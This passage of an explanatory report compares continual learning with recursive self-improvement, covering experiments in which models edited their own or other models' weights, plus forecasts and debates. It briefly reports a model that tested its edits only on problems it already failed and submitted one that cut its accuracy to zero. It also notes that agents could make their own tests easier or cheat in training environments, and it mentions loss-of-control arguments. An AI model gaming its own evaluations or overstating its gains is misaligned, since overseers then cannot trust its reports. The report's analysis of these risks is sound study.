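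SEAL's claim to continual learning is the weaker of the two, because the definition also requires the model to keep its earlier knowledge. The model's performance on earlier passages gradually declined as the researchers applied more self-edits. SEAL can therefore learn a single passage well and still fail when it has to learn a new set of tax rules every month.

Whether SEAL is recursive depends on how much of the improvement procedure has to change. The model writes the notes, so it is part of the procedure, and the rise from 40% to 47% suggests that its note-writing improved. That is a limited form of recursion under the definition used here. Pu and colleagues would not count it, because people designed the outer loop and the model can't revise it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the quality of the notes, because the outer loop changed both the model that wrote them and the model that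 learned from them. A cleaner test would have the model write notes on the same new passages before and after the outer loop, then train separate copies of the original model on each set.

### A model that edited its own weights

SEAL uses ordinary training, in which an algorithm calculates how to adjust the weights. In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues, a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model had improved itself without any training. They used the 27-billion-weight version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5 and blocked all training tools, so the model had to write each change to its weights as code.

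In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python workspace where it could read and edit a copy of its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times, either to test an edit or to inspect its hidden states, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next as it works. One session went as follows:

1. The model learned that 80.5% of its answers had reached the length limit before finishing, but that 96% of the finished ones were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound and that its problem was knowing when to stop.
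2. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, then edited a late layer where they differed. Its tests showed that these edits made it worse, so it dropped them.
3. It moved to an earlier layer and averaged the hidden states from 20 answers of each kind. The difference between the two averages gave it a direction, u, that pointed from finished answers towards unfinished ones.
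4. It changed two weight matrices in that layer by the formula W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW, which removes 5% of whatever a matrix W writes along u.

Three tests favoured this edit, and the model submitted it.

The best result came under a second protocol with an extra safeguard. The researchers' software tested each proposed edit once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit. In the first eight sessions, it withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best edit raised the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems that had not appeared in any session, with the model answering each one eight times. This edit made the same small change to one setting in every linear-attention layer (a layer that keeps a running summary of the text so far), and fewer answers then ran out of space. Another edit gained 4.0 points.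 The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) puts the gain from the third at 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

The best edit passes the test for self-improvement. People supplied the tools, including the formula for weakening a direction, but the model chose what to change and whether to submit it. The gain also persisted on hidden problems. However, this 6.6-point gain was the best of eight results. The average gain was about 1.4 points per session if each withdrawal counts as zero.

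The gain also seems to come mainly from finishing more answers. On one problem, the original model repeated one sentence 549 times until it ran out of space, while the edited model answered correctly. Finishing more answers makes the model more useful, but it is weaker evidence that the model can now do mathematics it couldn't do before.

Each of Fan and colleagues' eight sessions started from the model's original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before it, so no edit was applied on top of an earlier one. They write that the model's accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, which could give the impression that the edits accumulated. The gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points came from three separate attempts to improve the same model, and three unequal gains in random order would form a rising sequence one time in six.

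The study doesn't show recursion because the original model made every edit, with the same tools and instructions. The researchers leave having an edited model run the next session to future work. A matched comparison would be fairly simple to set up. The original model and the edited model would each run a series of sessions on identical copies of the original weights, with 20 runs of the copy per session. If the edited model produced larger gains, it would have become better at improving models as well as at finishing its answers.

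Another of the team's experiments already separates the model that makes an edit from the one that receives it. The researchers replaced a small block of weights in a copy of the model with random noise, and the copy then solved none of the test problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the faulty matrix and capped its extreme values. The copy's accuracy rose to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. On six image tests not used in the repair, the copy recovered 83% of the original's accuracy. Though the diagnosis is impressive, the result is better described as repair than as self-improvement, because the undamaged model did the reasoning and the copy remained worse than the original.

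The researchers also say that the ability "emerges with scale". The 2-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 made no edits to itself, while the 4- and 9-billion-weight versions made random changes that broke them. These results fit the claim, but they come from a few sessions with one family of models. The paper had not been peer-reviewed, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November.

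### A model that edited another model

Two weeks before the Illinois preprint appeared, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post describing how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of another model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The smaller model has about 800 million weights and often repeated itself until it reached the length limit. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Astra traced the loops to one direction in two layers and weakened it by changing 0.016% of the weights. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, then rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

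Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor and got a similar result by a different method. Claude left the internal layers unchanged and edited the final stage, where the model chooses its next word. Its edits included changing how likely the model was to write "Wait" and how likely it was to end its reasoning.

| Model making the edit | Model receiving it | Test | Before | After |
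|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (MIT post) | Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Kundu) | Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | 6.7% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Fan and colleagues) | Itself | 490 hidden maths problems | 57.2% | 63.8% |

The gains in the first two rows are much larger, but neither case is self-improvement, because Astra and Claude were no better afterwards. Even if we treated the editor and the small model as a single system, the improvement would be recursive only if the better small model helped with later edits.

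Part of Claude's gain also came from edits that made the small model's choice of words more random. People can get the same effect without changing the weights, by raising a standard setting called temperature. Kundu found that this alone accounted for about a third of the gain on MATH-500. Fan and colleagues guarded against the problem by blocking edits to the final stage and edits that only rescaled a whole block of weights.

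Both small-model results also depended on a fault that was holding the model back. The MIT team tried the same approach on Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. Gemma's MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Kundu's edits to Gemma didn't help. Removing a fault can release an ability that a model already has, but it may do little if the model lacks that ability.

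The editors' skill may be narrower than these results suggest. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several leading models on 42 tasks that involved reading, repairing or writing weights. The models could identify what some small networks did and write simple ones that worked, but they could not yet repair language models. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, told the Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had trained on people's earlier experiments of this kind. If so, Astra was applying a known technique, which can still be useful but is weaker evidence that it could discover better ones.

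### When systems judge their own progress

In the Illinois session described above, the edit gained 7.3 points on the model's own tests, from 22.4% to 29.6% (the figures are rounded), but only 1.1 points on the hidden problems.

Different token limits may explain part of the difference between the model's own tests and the hidden test. Its own tests allowed 4,096 tokens per answer, while the hidden test allowed 16,384. Most of its answers had run out of space at the lower limit, so an edit that helped it finish could raise its score more there. But the model had also tested the edit on the same problems it used to find the edit, which may also have inflated its measured gain. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test the edit on unseen problems at the lower limit.

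The choice of test problems can also hide damage. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so no edit could lower its score. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on hidden problems from 47.5% to zero.

Even with a sensible test, a system can overestimate its improvement if it tries many changes and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose an agent that solves half of all tasks tries 20 changes, none of which has any effect, and tests each on a fresh set of 100 tasks. Luck alone will typically move each score up or down by about 5 points. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to improve the score by about 9 points, but the gain will disappear on new tasks. The more changes a system tries, the more it needs a final test that wasn't used to choose among them.

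The problem is worse when a system has only its own assessment to rely on. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that systems use to judge their changes, from formal proof checkers at the top to unaided self-assessment at the bottom. In the papers they survey, systems with higher-ranked signals demonstrated stronger self-improvement. They cite an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to do so can make their answers worse. By 2026, most new systems for revising answers relied on an outside signal, such as running the code or looking up the facts.

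Self-revision can also improve the wrong thing. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a study in which nine language models revised literary translations across seven language pairs. The gains were mainly in fluency, style and terminology, while faithfulness to the original improved less, and less consistently. A system that scored its translations on how well they read could therefore show steady progress while leaving many mistranslations in place.

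The matched comparison for recursion needs the same protection, because an agent that can revise its own tests could make them easier to pass. Evaluators must therefore test the old and revised procedures on the same hidden tasks, with scoring that neither procedure can change.

### What the 2026 surveys conclude

The 2026 surveys find much self-improvement but very little evidence that it is recursive. Nearly all the work that Chen, Wang and Qu cover is bounded self-improvement, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the papers they surveyed have not yet demonstrated recursive self-improvement in robots.

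*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* lists many "RSI methods", but it applies the term to any system that modifies itself, keeps the changes and uses the result to work and modify itself further. It doesn't require the later changes to be better than those the old procedure would have produced. The list shows that researchers have built many systems in which recursive gains could occur, but most have not yet been tested with a matched comparison.

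The surveys can cover only published work. Chen, Wang and Qu note that the most advanced efforts may be inside the leading AI companies, where outsiders see only what the companies choose to release. Those companies could run the matched comparison, since they have the old models, training procedures and computing power it requires.

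## Why the two are confused, and where they really connect

Continual learning can be tested by checking whether a system still knows last year's law, and recursive self-improvement by a matched comparison of two improvement procedures. These tests have little in common, yet people who know the field often treat the two as one subject, partly because of loose wording and partly because there are real connections between them.

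### "Improving over time"

*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the subject, defines continual learning as the ability of a system to keep improving throughout its existence. This definition covers a maths assistant that practises for years, even if it takes in no new information and forgets its French. It also covers a chatbot that engineers upgrade every month and an assistant that rewrites its own practice method. A reader who starts from this definition can move from "it keeps learning" to "it improves itself recursively" without noticing that the second claim is stronger.

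The usual sign of this confusion is the word "better" used without saying what has improved. When a company announces that its assistant gets better every week, it could mean that the assistant knows the latest rules, solves harder problems or has become more efficient at improving itself. Each of these claims needs different evidence, so the announcement means little until the company says which one it means.

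### The same complaint about frozen weights

Recursive self-improvement and continual learning are both responses to the complaint that a model's weights are frozen after its release. A reader who is told only that a new system is "no longer frozen" therefore can't tell which of the two it does.

What produced a change and what the system can do afterwards are more useful for telling the two apart than whether the weights changed. Cursor's frequent weight updates aren't self-improvement, because engineers run them, while the Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence of recursion with frozen weights.

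Safety testers have a good reason to group the two. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* points out that tests on the released version of a system can't show what it becomes if it keeps learning after deployment. This limit applies both to a tax assistant that learns new rules and to an agent that rewrites itself. It applies much less to a series of successor models, because developers can test each frozen successor before releasing it.

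### Training on self-generated data

The same technique can serve either recursive self-improvement or continual learning. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, Yang (2026) trained models on machine-written text in two quite different experiments.

In one study, Yang wanted a model to learn the contents of 265 articles and books. A model usually needs training on many phrasings of a fact before it can use it, and a small collection states most facts only once. Yang therefore had GPT-4 identify the people, places and ideas in each text and write new passages about how they were related, then trained a smaller model on these passages, mixed with some general text to limit forgetting. The smaller model's accuracy on questions about the collection kept rising as the synthetic text grew to 455 million tokens. This is continual learning, since the facts came from the collection.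 It is poor evidence of self-improvement because, as Yang acknowledges, GPT-4 was far more capable than the model being trained.

The other experiment ruled out help from a stronger teacher model. Yang and his colleagues found pairs of similar documents in a fixed collection and trained a model to write one of each pair from the other. They used it to produce new documents from the whole collection, such as a coding tutorial based on a research paper, and trained on the old and new text together. They compared the result with a model that used the same computing power to reread the original documents. To show how much more real data would have helped, they also trained a model on 20 times as much unique text. The synthetic text gave about 43% of the improvement from that extra data for a model with 3 billion weights and 58% for one with 6 billion. The models learned no new facts about the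 world but got more out of the text they had, which is closer to self-improvement, although people designed every step.

The description "it trains on its own data" fits both kinds of experiment. Telling them apart requires checking where the facts in the data came from, which model wrote the data, and whether the test measured new knowledge or general ability.

### Comparisons with people

A human tax adviser might spend a year reading amendments, practising on difficult cases and discovering that she remembers an amendment better if she writes an example for it. Reading the amendments is continual learning, and the practice is self-improvement. If writing examples makes her later studying more effective, that is recursion on a small scale. Her colleagues would call all three learning on the job.

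People do all of this with one brain, so an AI system that "learns like a person" seems able to do all of it too. Phrases such as "AI employee" and "digital apprentice" encourage the same assumption. We can check it by splitting the person's progress into its parts and asking which of them the AI system has shown.

The comparison also leaves out some differences. The adviser can choose what and how to study, but she can't change the rules by which her brain cells strengthen their connections. A software agent may be able to change both what and how it studies and its underlying learning rules. People also lose skills they don't use, so a system that learned like a person could still forget. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that the brain's learning systems overlap, with connections changing over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime. In a language model, by contrast,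 the context window and the weights are clearly separate, so developers can tell which one holds a lesson.

### Notes sold as learning

The blog post *The Reality of 'Continual Learning'* summarises a report in the technology publication The Information about startups that advertise "self-learning" products. According to the post, most of these products store a user's preferences in an external memory and retrieve them later. Others adjust the model while it works on a task, but the adjustments don't last.

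Only the products with a lasting memory can count as continual learning. The post objects that storing preferences doesn't improve the model's core reasoning. This corrects one confusion but introduces another. The objection would be a fair reply to a claim of self-improvement, but continual learning doesn't require better reasoning.

A buyer can check whether a product has learned by running the same tasks with and without its memory, as *Learning on the Job* does. If the product does worse without the memory only because it no longer has a record that the user likes short answers, it had learned only a little.

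Who can add to the memory also matters. In the post's example, an employee keeps telling a company's AI system that he is the chief executive. If the system learns this, it might show him salary records. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, deals with the problem by specifying who may update the model.

### When the "self" is a product line

ChatGPT can now answer questions about events it had no information on two years ago, and it no longer makes some of the mistakes its users complained about. This learning took place in the company and across its line of models, not within any single model, but a scientist who studied only the product could reasonably conclude that it had learned from experience.

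If an old ChatGPT model wrote code or training data for a new one, people may say that ChatGPT improved itself. This is easy to say because the name stays the same when the model behind it changes. Version numbers help because "version 4 helped to build version 5" doesn't imply that version 4 learned anything or became more capable.

Simon Lermen argues that even a fully automated version of this process would not be recursive self-improvement in the original sense. On his reading, Yudkowsky meant in 2008 that a running AI would rewrite the algorithm it was thinking with. An AI that noticed its working memory was too small, for example, would enlarge that memory directly. AI systems that automate research instead do what human researchers do, such as selecting data, adjusting settings and improving the environments in which models train. The model they work on is a black box to them, even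 if it is a copy of themselves, so they might know that their memory is poor but not know how to fix it.

Yudkowsky concluded that direct self-rewriting would almost certainly make capabilities rise very fast, while Lermen expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, but with slower feedback. Lermen also suggests that an AI that understood its own workings would probably know how they encode its preferences, so it might be able to preserve those preferences through a rewrite. Automated researchers would have to solve the problem of preserving preferences again for every successor, and the goals of later models could drift. The process could also go wrong if models learned to cheat in training environments designed by their less capable predecessors. Lermen expects both routes to lead by default to people losing control.

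Some of Lermen's readers replied that the wider use of the term is now too common to resist, and that an adjective would distinguish the two meanings. One suggested "introspective" for a system that observes and changes its own thinking, and "extrospective" for AI that automates ordinary research.

The reply seems right about the word. Lermen's sense may be the term's original one, but the idea is older, and the machine that Good described in 1965 designed other machines. But adding an adjective won't prevent the more serious mistake of applying a conclusion about one process to the other. The argument for a very fast rise relies on self-understanding and quick feedback, so anyone who applies it to automated research has to show that automated research has both.

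The two processes have also begun to overlap. The model that Fan and colleagues studied inspected its own hidden states and used what it found to edit its weights, which is a modest form of introspection. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 made similar repairs to other models, so the skill looks more like general knowledge of neural networks than a model's special access to itself. This fits Lermen's view that current systems have no privileged insight into how they work.

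### Chen's case for studying them together

In *Never Stop Learning*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Deli Chen argues at length for joining the two subjects. He produced the survey as a personal project, partly with an automated research system.

Chen distinguishes the two by what they require. Continual learning requires a sequence of new data and the retention of earlier knowledge, but the model need not generate its own training signal. Self-improvement requires that self-generated signal, while sequential new data and retention are optional. He connects the two because both face the same technical problem of changing a model's weights without damaging what it could already do.

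Good evidence supports this overlap. Chen cites findings that training a model on human preferences lowered its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by 1 to 3 points on average. Chen also cites findings that as few as 100 steps of further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Developers limit this damage with methods much like those of continual learning. They penalise a model for moving too far from its starting version, which resembles elastic weight consolidation but doesn't single out the important weights. They also use replay, or train only a small set of added weights.

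How serious the damage is remains unclear. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that developers already train models in several very different stages, which couldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. In the studies it cites, larger models and pretrained models forget less. But Transformer mentions some evidence that larger models forget more, so size alone can't be relied on to prevent forgetting.

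Chen also proposes a mathematical limit on doing both well. Let ε be the amount of forgetting that developers will tolerate, and δ the shortfall from the best possible self-improvement. Suppose a model with d weights trains on T tasks, and the directions in which the tasks push its weights conflict with one another by at least γ. If self-improvement can change r independent directions, Chen states that no setting of the weights can meet both targets unless

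ε + δ ≥ γ(T − 1) × r/d

He only sketches a proof. The inequality also adds a loss of accuracy to a shortfall in reward, which have no common unit. Even if the inequality holds, it rules out very little, because many directions can't all conflict strongly with one another. If each task's push has a length of at most 1, the sum of the pushes has a squared length of at most T − T(T − 1)γ. A squared length can't be negative, so γ(T − 1) is at most 1, and the limit is at most r/d. For a self-improvement method that changes 10 million directions in a model with 10 billion weights, r/d is 0.001.

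Chen's practical proposal is more convincing. He recommends tests that alternate rounds of continual learning with rounds of self-improvement and measure both the gain and the forgetting. Testing only one process could miss the harm it does to the other.

### Yang's three-part definition

Yang goes further and puts both ideas into one definition. He considers systems that store knowledge in weights and that developers create through an expensive first phase of training. Such a system is "continually self-improving" if it has three properties:

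1. After the first phase, it keeps adding new knowledge to its weights without catastrophically forgetting its existing capabilities.
2. It generates its own training signals, and these improve it beyond what existing human-made signals can achieve.
3. It decides for itself which learning algorithm to use.

The first property is continual learning in the weights, and the second is a demanding form of self-improvement. The third comes close to recursion, but a system could choose its own algorithm without choosing a better one. Yang's definition is a reasonable description of a goal, but it isn't evidence that recursive self-improvement needs continual learning, because it requires the system to have both.

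Yang also studies the three properties in separate systems, using the two experiments with synthetic text for the first two. For the third, Yang and his colleagues had language models propose research ideas, then used software to carry out each idea and feed the result into the next round. One task was to train a small model to reason about mathematics, and another was to train a small language model faster. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding improvements on both tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best result on the mathematics task but soon stopped improving.

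In this search, AI improved the training of other models, but the Claude models themselves were no better at the end. A further experiment came closer to recursion by using the results to train a model to propose better ideas. The model's ideas improved on average, but its best idea did not.

### Whether recursive self-improvement needs continual learning

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that frozen weights limit a model more than many people think. He imagines training a language model on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors, and then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could neither answer hard questions that go beyond the books nor develop the subject further.

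Byrnes reasons that for each token a model writes, it passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of the layers before it. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. If a subject has too many new ideas that depend on one another in this way, the model runs out of layers before it reaches the last of them. Byrnes doesn't think writing notes would help, because the model would read them with the same weights, so they would be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks. A student could learn the subject in weeks or months because her brain changes as she studies.

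One reply is that each token the model writes carries the result of the model's last layer back to its first, so a long chain of reasoning can have many more steps than the model has layers. With enough practice, a model might learn to write explanations that its own early layers could use quickly, and these would work rather like updated weights. Also, AI research may not require anything as new as linear algebra once was. Nobody has run Byrnes's experiment, so for now both sides have to rely on argument.

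If Byrnes is right, a model that only adds to its notes will eventually stop improving. But this doesn't mean that recursive self-improvement needs continual learning in the narrow sense. One of his main examples of real continual learning is AlphaZero, a program that became an expert at board games by playing against itself. It needed no outside information while it learned, and its developers could have frozen its weights once it was good enough. Byrnes's argument requires the weights to change at some point, and training a successor model changes them.

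A chain of frozen models could therefore be recursive. Suppose model A designs a training method that adds 5 points to a standard learner's score. Developers use the method to train model B, which designs one that adds 7 points to the same learner's score with the same computing budget. Model C, trained by B's method, designs one that adds 9. None of the models learns while in use, but each is better than the last at producing improvements. Such a chain is possible in principle, but nobody has published a matched comparison that demonstrates one.

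Byrnes also believes that a closed group of language models couldn't invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. If he is right, this would limit a chain of successors too, but he hasn't argued for this belief in the same detail.

Each successor in the chain must retain the ability to design training methods, or the chain ends, but it can lose other skills, such as French. The chain probably also needs information from outside. Chen cites Shumailov and colleagues, who found that rarer kinds of content disappear when successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones. Other researchers he cites prevented this by keeping real data in the training mix. Checking the generated answers, for example with a proof checker, may also help, but Chen notes that nobody has worked out when such checks are enough.

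Continual learning could speed up recursive self-improvement, since a system could apply a useful lesson before the next model is ready. But more frequent updates don't always produce a larger gain. If a new model arrives every four months and each one makes research 10% more productive, productivity rises by about 33% over a year (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). With monthly updates of 2% each, it would rise by about 27% (1.02¹² ≈ 1.27).

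In the near term, developers may also find it easier to automate a model's practice before release than its learning afterwards. As a rough estimate, three months of computing on a gigawatt of power costs $3 billion, which would buy 300 trillion tokens at $10 per million. If a practice task takes 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens each, that covers more than 900 million tasks. People couldn't write that many, but a model might write them for its successor. The process would be recursive if the successor then wrote more useful training tasks.

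### Whether continual learning leads to recursion

A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts usually learns the next one faster. If continual learning also made machines faster learners, it might turn into recursive self-improvement without anyone planning it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* uses the mathematician example but finds that current language models are weakest at using what they have learned to learn faster. They have trained on a huge number of tasks but can't be relied on to learn a new field quickly.

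Learning can even make a network worse at learning, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. It is the counterpart of catastrophic forgetting, with old tasks interfering with new ones. Common training techniques reduce it considerably, and some researchers think experiments exaggerate it by switching abruptly between tasks. Still, a system could learn continually for years without becoming more efficient at learning.

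Faster learning is also not always recursive. A model may learn its hundredth subject quickly just because it already knows more that is relevant, even if engineers wrote its training algorithm and the algorithm never changes. To be recursive, the system has to improve how it learns, which it can do to different degrees. In Absolute Zero, a model invents its own practice tasks, but people designed the method that updates its weights. SICA, a coding agent, rewrites its own code and tools, and its score on SWE-bench rose from 17% to 53%. This is self-improvement and may include recursion, but a rising score is not enough to establish that.

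The most plausible route from continual learning to recursive self-improvement is through AI research. Some researchers work on better ways to update agents after release. An AI system that automated the whole field would have to do this work, and one that learned well from experience would probably become better at it. The connection is limited because researchers also design new kinds of network and train models from scratch, neither of which is continual learning. The route has four steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

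| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An agent learns lasting lessons from doing AI research | Partial. Agents can store notes and skills, but this hasn't made them as good as experienced people at whole research projects. |
| It uses them to design a better way of updating agents | Indirect. The models in Yang's search found better ways to train small models, which is a related task. |
| The agent adopts the new method | Shown for the harness. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both run on code that they have rewritten. |
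| It then learns better than it would have with the old method | Mostly argued. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed editor comes closest to a test. |

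## Keeping the two apart in a forecast

If continual learning reliably led to recursive self-improvement, a forecaster could treat them as one event. The evidence for that is thin, so each needs its own probability. Suppose a forecaster considers what AI developers will have achieved by the end of 2030 and settles on these invented figures:

| | Recursive self-improvement | No recursive self-improvement | Total |
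|---|---|---|---|
| **Continual learning** | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| **No continual learning** | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| **Total** | 45% | 55% | 100% |

Someone then asks her how likely "self-learning AI" is by that date. Her answer is 25% if the phrase requires both achievements and 70% (25 + 20 + 25) if either is enough. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore publish 25% and 70%, and readers would think they disagreed. Even 25% may be too high, because the person asking may want one system that does both, and developers could achieve the two in separate systems.

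People who merge the two also overreact to news. If continual learning arrives early, the forecaster can rule out the second row, and her probability of recursion rises from 45% to 50% (25/50). Someone who treats the two as one would consider recursion almost certain. If she instead learns that continual learning won't arrive by 2030, her probability of recursion falls only to 40% (20/50). A forecaster who thinks each helps the other a lot should put more than 25% in the top left cell, where others can see the assumption and dispute it.

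### Two questions in place of one

The forecaster could replace "Will there be self-learning AI by the end of 2030?" with these questions:

- Continual learning: By the end of 2030, will an independent tester report that an AI system on public sale took in monthly updates for six months and then answered at least 80% of questions about changes from those months, in new sessions with web search off, while its score on a fixed set of older tasks fell by no more than 2 percentage points?
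- Recursive self-improvement: By the end of 2030, will an independent tester report that an AI system revised its improvement procedure, and that the revised procedure produced gains at least 25% larger than the old one on hidden tasks, over ten runs of each with the same starting model, data and computing budget?

The thresholds are arbitrary, but question writers have to fix them in advance, along with the treatment of borderline cases. For continual learning, they should state whether notes in the harness count or only changes to the weights, since the notes are much easier to achieve. For recursive self-improvement, they should state whether people may approve the revision and whether the "system" can be a whole laboratory.

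Both questions are about what a tester will report, and a report is less likely than the achievement itself. If the forecaster gives recursion a 45% chance and thinks there is a 60% chance that anyone would then publish such a test, she should answer 27%. The gap between achievement and report could be large. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, finds that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that could supply some of the missing evidence, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. A rise in that share would suggest growing automation, but it wouldn't settle the question about recursion.

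The question's criteria also leave out the phrase "recursive self-improvement", because people use it to mean such different things. Whitfill and Cunningham, researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, avoid it as a technical term for the same reason. In a paper with seven other economists, they ask instead whether the feedback from AI improving AI is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress speeds up even if the number of researchers, the computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. A system could pass the test for recursion above and still fall well short of self-sustaining acceleration.

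### Patel's case for learning at work

AI progress could speed up by two routes. On the research route, AI systems speed up the work that produces successor models. On the deployment route, many copies of a model learn from the jobs they do and pool the lessons.

The deployment route owes much of its prominence to Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models for his show, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the results five out of ten and had no good way to improve them. His human editors got better by noticing small things about what the audience liked, but when a session ended, the model lost whatever it had picked up. He compares writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong, a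 method that would not let a beginner play well at the first attempt, whatever the notes said.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He expected the value of the models to jump once that happened, because copies of a model could work in thousands of firms and combine what they learned, while a human accountant learns from only one career. He called the possible result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thought it could produce something close to superintelligence without better algorithms.

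Pooling what the copies learn would be continual learning on an enormous scale by the definitions used here, but it need not be recursive. The pooled model would become far more capable even if the copies kept learning at the same rate by the same method. This case belongs in the top right cell of the forecaster's table, and someone who watched only for recursion could miss it.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that the laboratories' own behaviour suggested that human-like learning was not close. The laboratories were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, but a system that learned like a person would pick up such skills at work.

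*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, predicts that the best model would attract the most demanding work, learn the most from it and pull further ahead. Laboratories would also have a reason to release models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June, and under continual learning it would have missed four months of lessons from customers. Customers would find it hard to switch, because leaving a model that had learned their business would be like dismissing an experienced employee.

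The weakest part of Patel's argument is pooling, which means merging many customers' versions into the main model. He acknowledges that this is different from updating one customer's weights and may be harder. He expects developers to solve it in time but doesn't say how. The experiments on forgetting give some reason to doubt this, since training on even one new set of facts can damage what a model knew. A tax firm may also refuse to share lessons from confidential files, and Patel asks how developers would stop users from planting something malicious in the shared model.

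Without pooling, each customer would have a separate model that learned from only one business. These models could still be valuable, but they would lack the pooled learning that drives the explosion Patel describes. They could also be expensive, because chips run a set of weights efficiently only when they process many requests together, more than 2,400 at once by Patel's estimate for one large model. A big company might generate that many, but he estimates that an individual with personal weights could pay over a hundred times as much per request.

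### Replies to Patel

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disputes that continual learning is a bottleneck. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he objects to measuring language models against human learning. Aircraft designers stopped imitating birds, and he thinks AI developers can also get the same result by a different method. Models already pick up a user's context quickly, and ChatGPT's memory feature had become much more useful to him. As models and their surrounding systems grow, he expects them to do something indistinguishable from how people learn on the job, without a breakthrough in continual learning.

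Lambert and Patel disagree partly about what "continual learning" means. Lambert expects it soon if a system with good notes and a long context qualifies, but such a system would not impress Patel. They also disagree about whether notes can convey skills as well as facts. One could test this by giving an AI video editor six months of feedback and comparing its improvement with a new hire's. Neither writer reports such a test.

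Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts more of Patel's argument. In a reply under the essay, he agreed that learning on the job is very useful and that mass automation of office work was unlikely without further progress. But he thought reinforcement learning, in which training makes successful behaviour more likely, could work much as people learn. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and an AI could do the same with feedback from colleagues and its own judgement of the results.

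Greenblatt thinks current AI does this worse than people for two reasons. It is less reliable at judging its own work, especially when it is also being trained to satisfy that judgement, and it learns less from each example. He thinks both are differences of degree and are already shrinking. He also thinks something other than learning limits AI's performance on most useful tasks. In 2025, for instance, AI systems could not match what a human programmer could do in three hours, which is too little time for learning on the job to explain much of the difference.

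Greenblatt also expects developers to automate AI research fully before AI can learn as much as a person from the same experience and the same amount of computing. He estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, and he expects training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, which is over 3,000 lifetimes. If AI learned as efficiently as a person, a single training run of that size would produce something vastly superhuman almost at once. He thinks developers will automate research before then by making up for inefficient learning with more data and computing power. If he is right, a long delay in human-like learning is weak evidence against recursive self-improvement.

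In another reply under the essay, a co-writer of the scenario *AI 2027* gave even odds of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because automated research would speed up the discovery of better learning methods. Developers might begin with an extra round of training every week, move to every day, and replace this with a more elegant method within months. The two dates differ mostly because the forecasters disagree about the research route, and a single forecast for "self-learning AI" would have hidden that disagreement.

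### Ord's condition on cycle time

Many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion have capability, A, grow smoothly at a rate of kAʳ. If r is greater than 1, capability grows towards infinity as a fixed date approaches. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this singular growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Few if any researchers expect capability to become infinite, but they may expect it to grow this way for a while.

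Ord points out that AI doesn't improve smoothly. A laboratory builds a model, the model helps with research, and the laboratory builds the next one. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth cycle takes and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord proves that growth is singular only if both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

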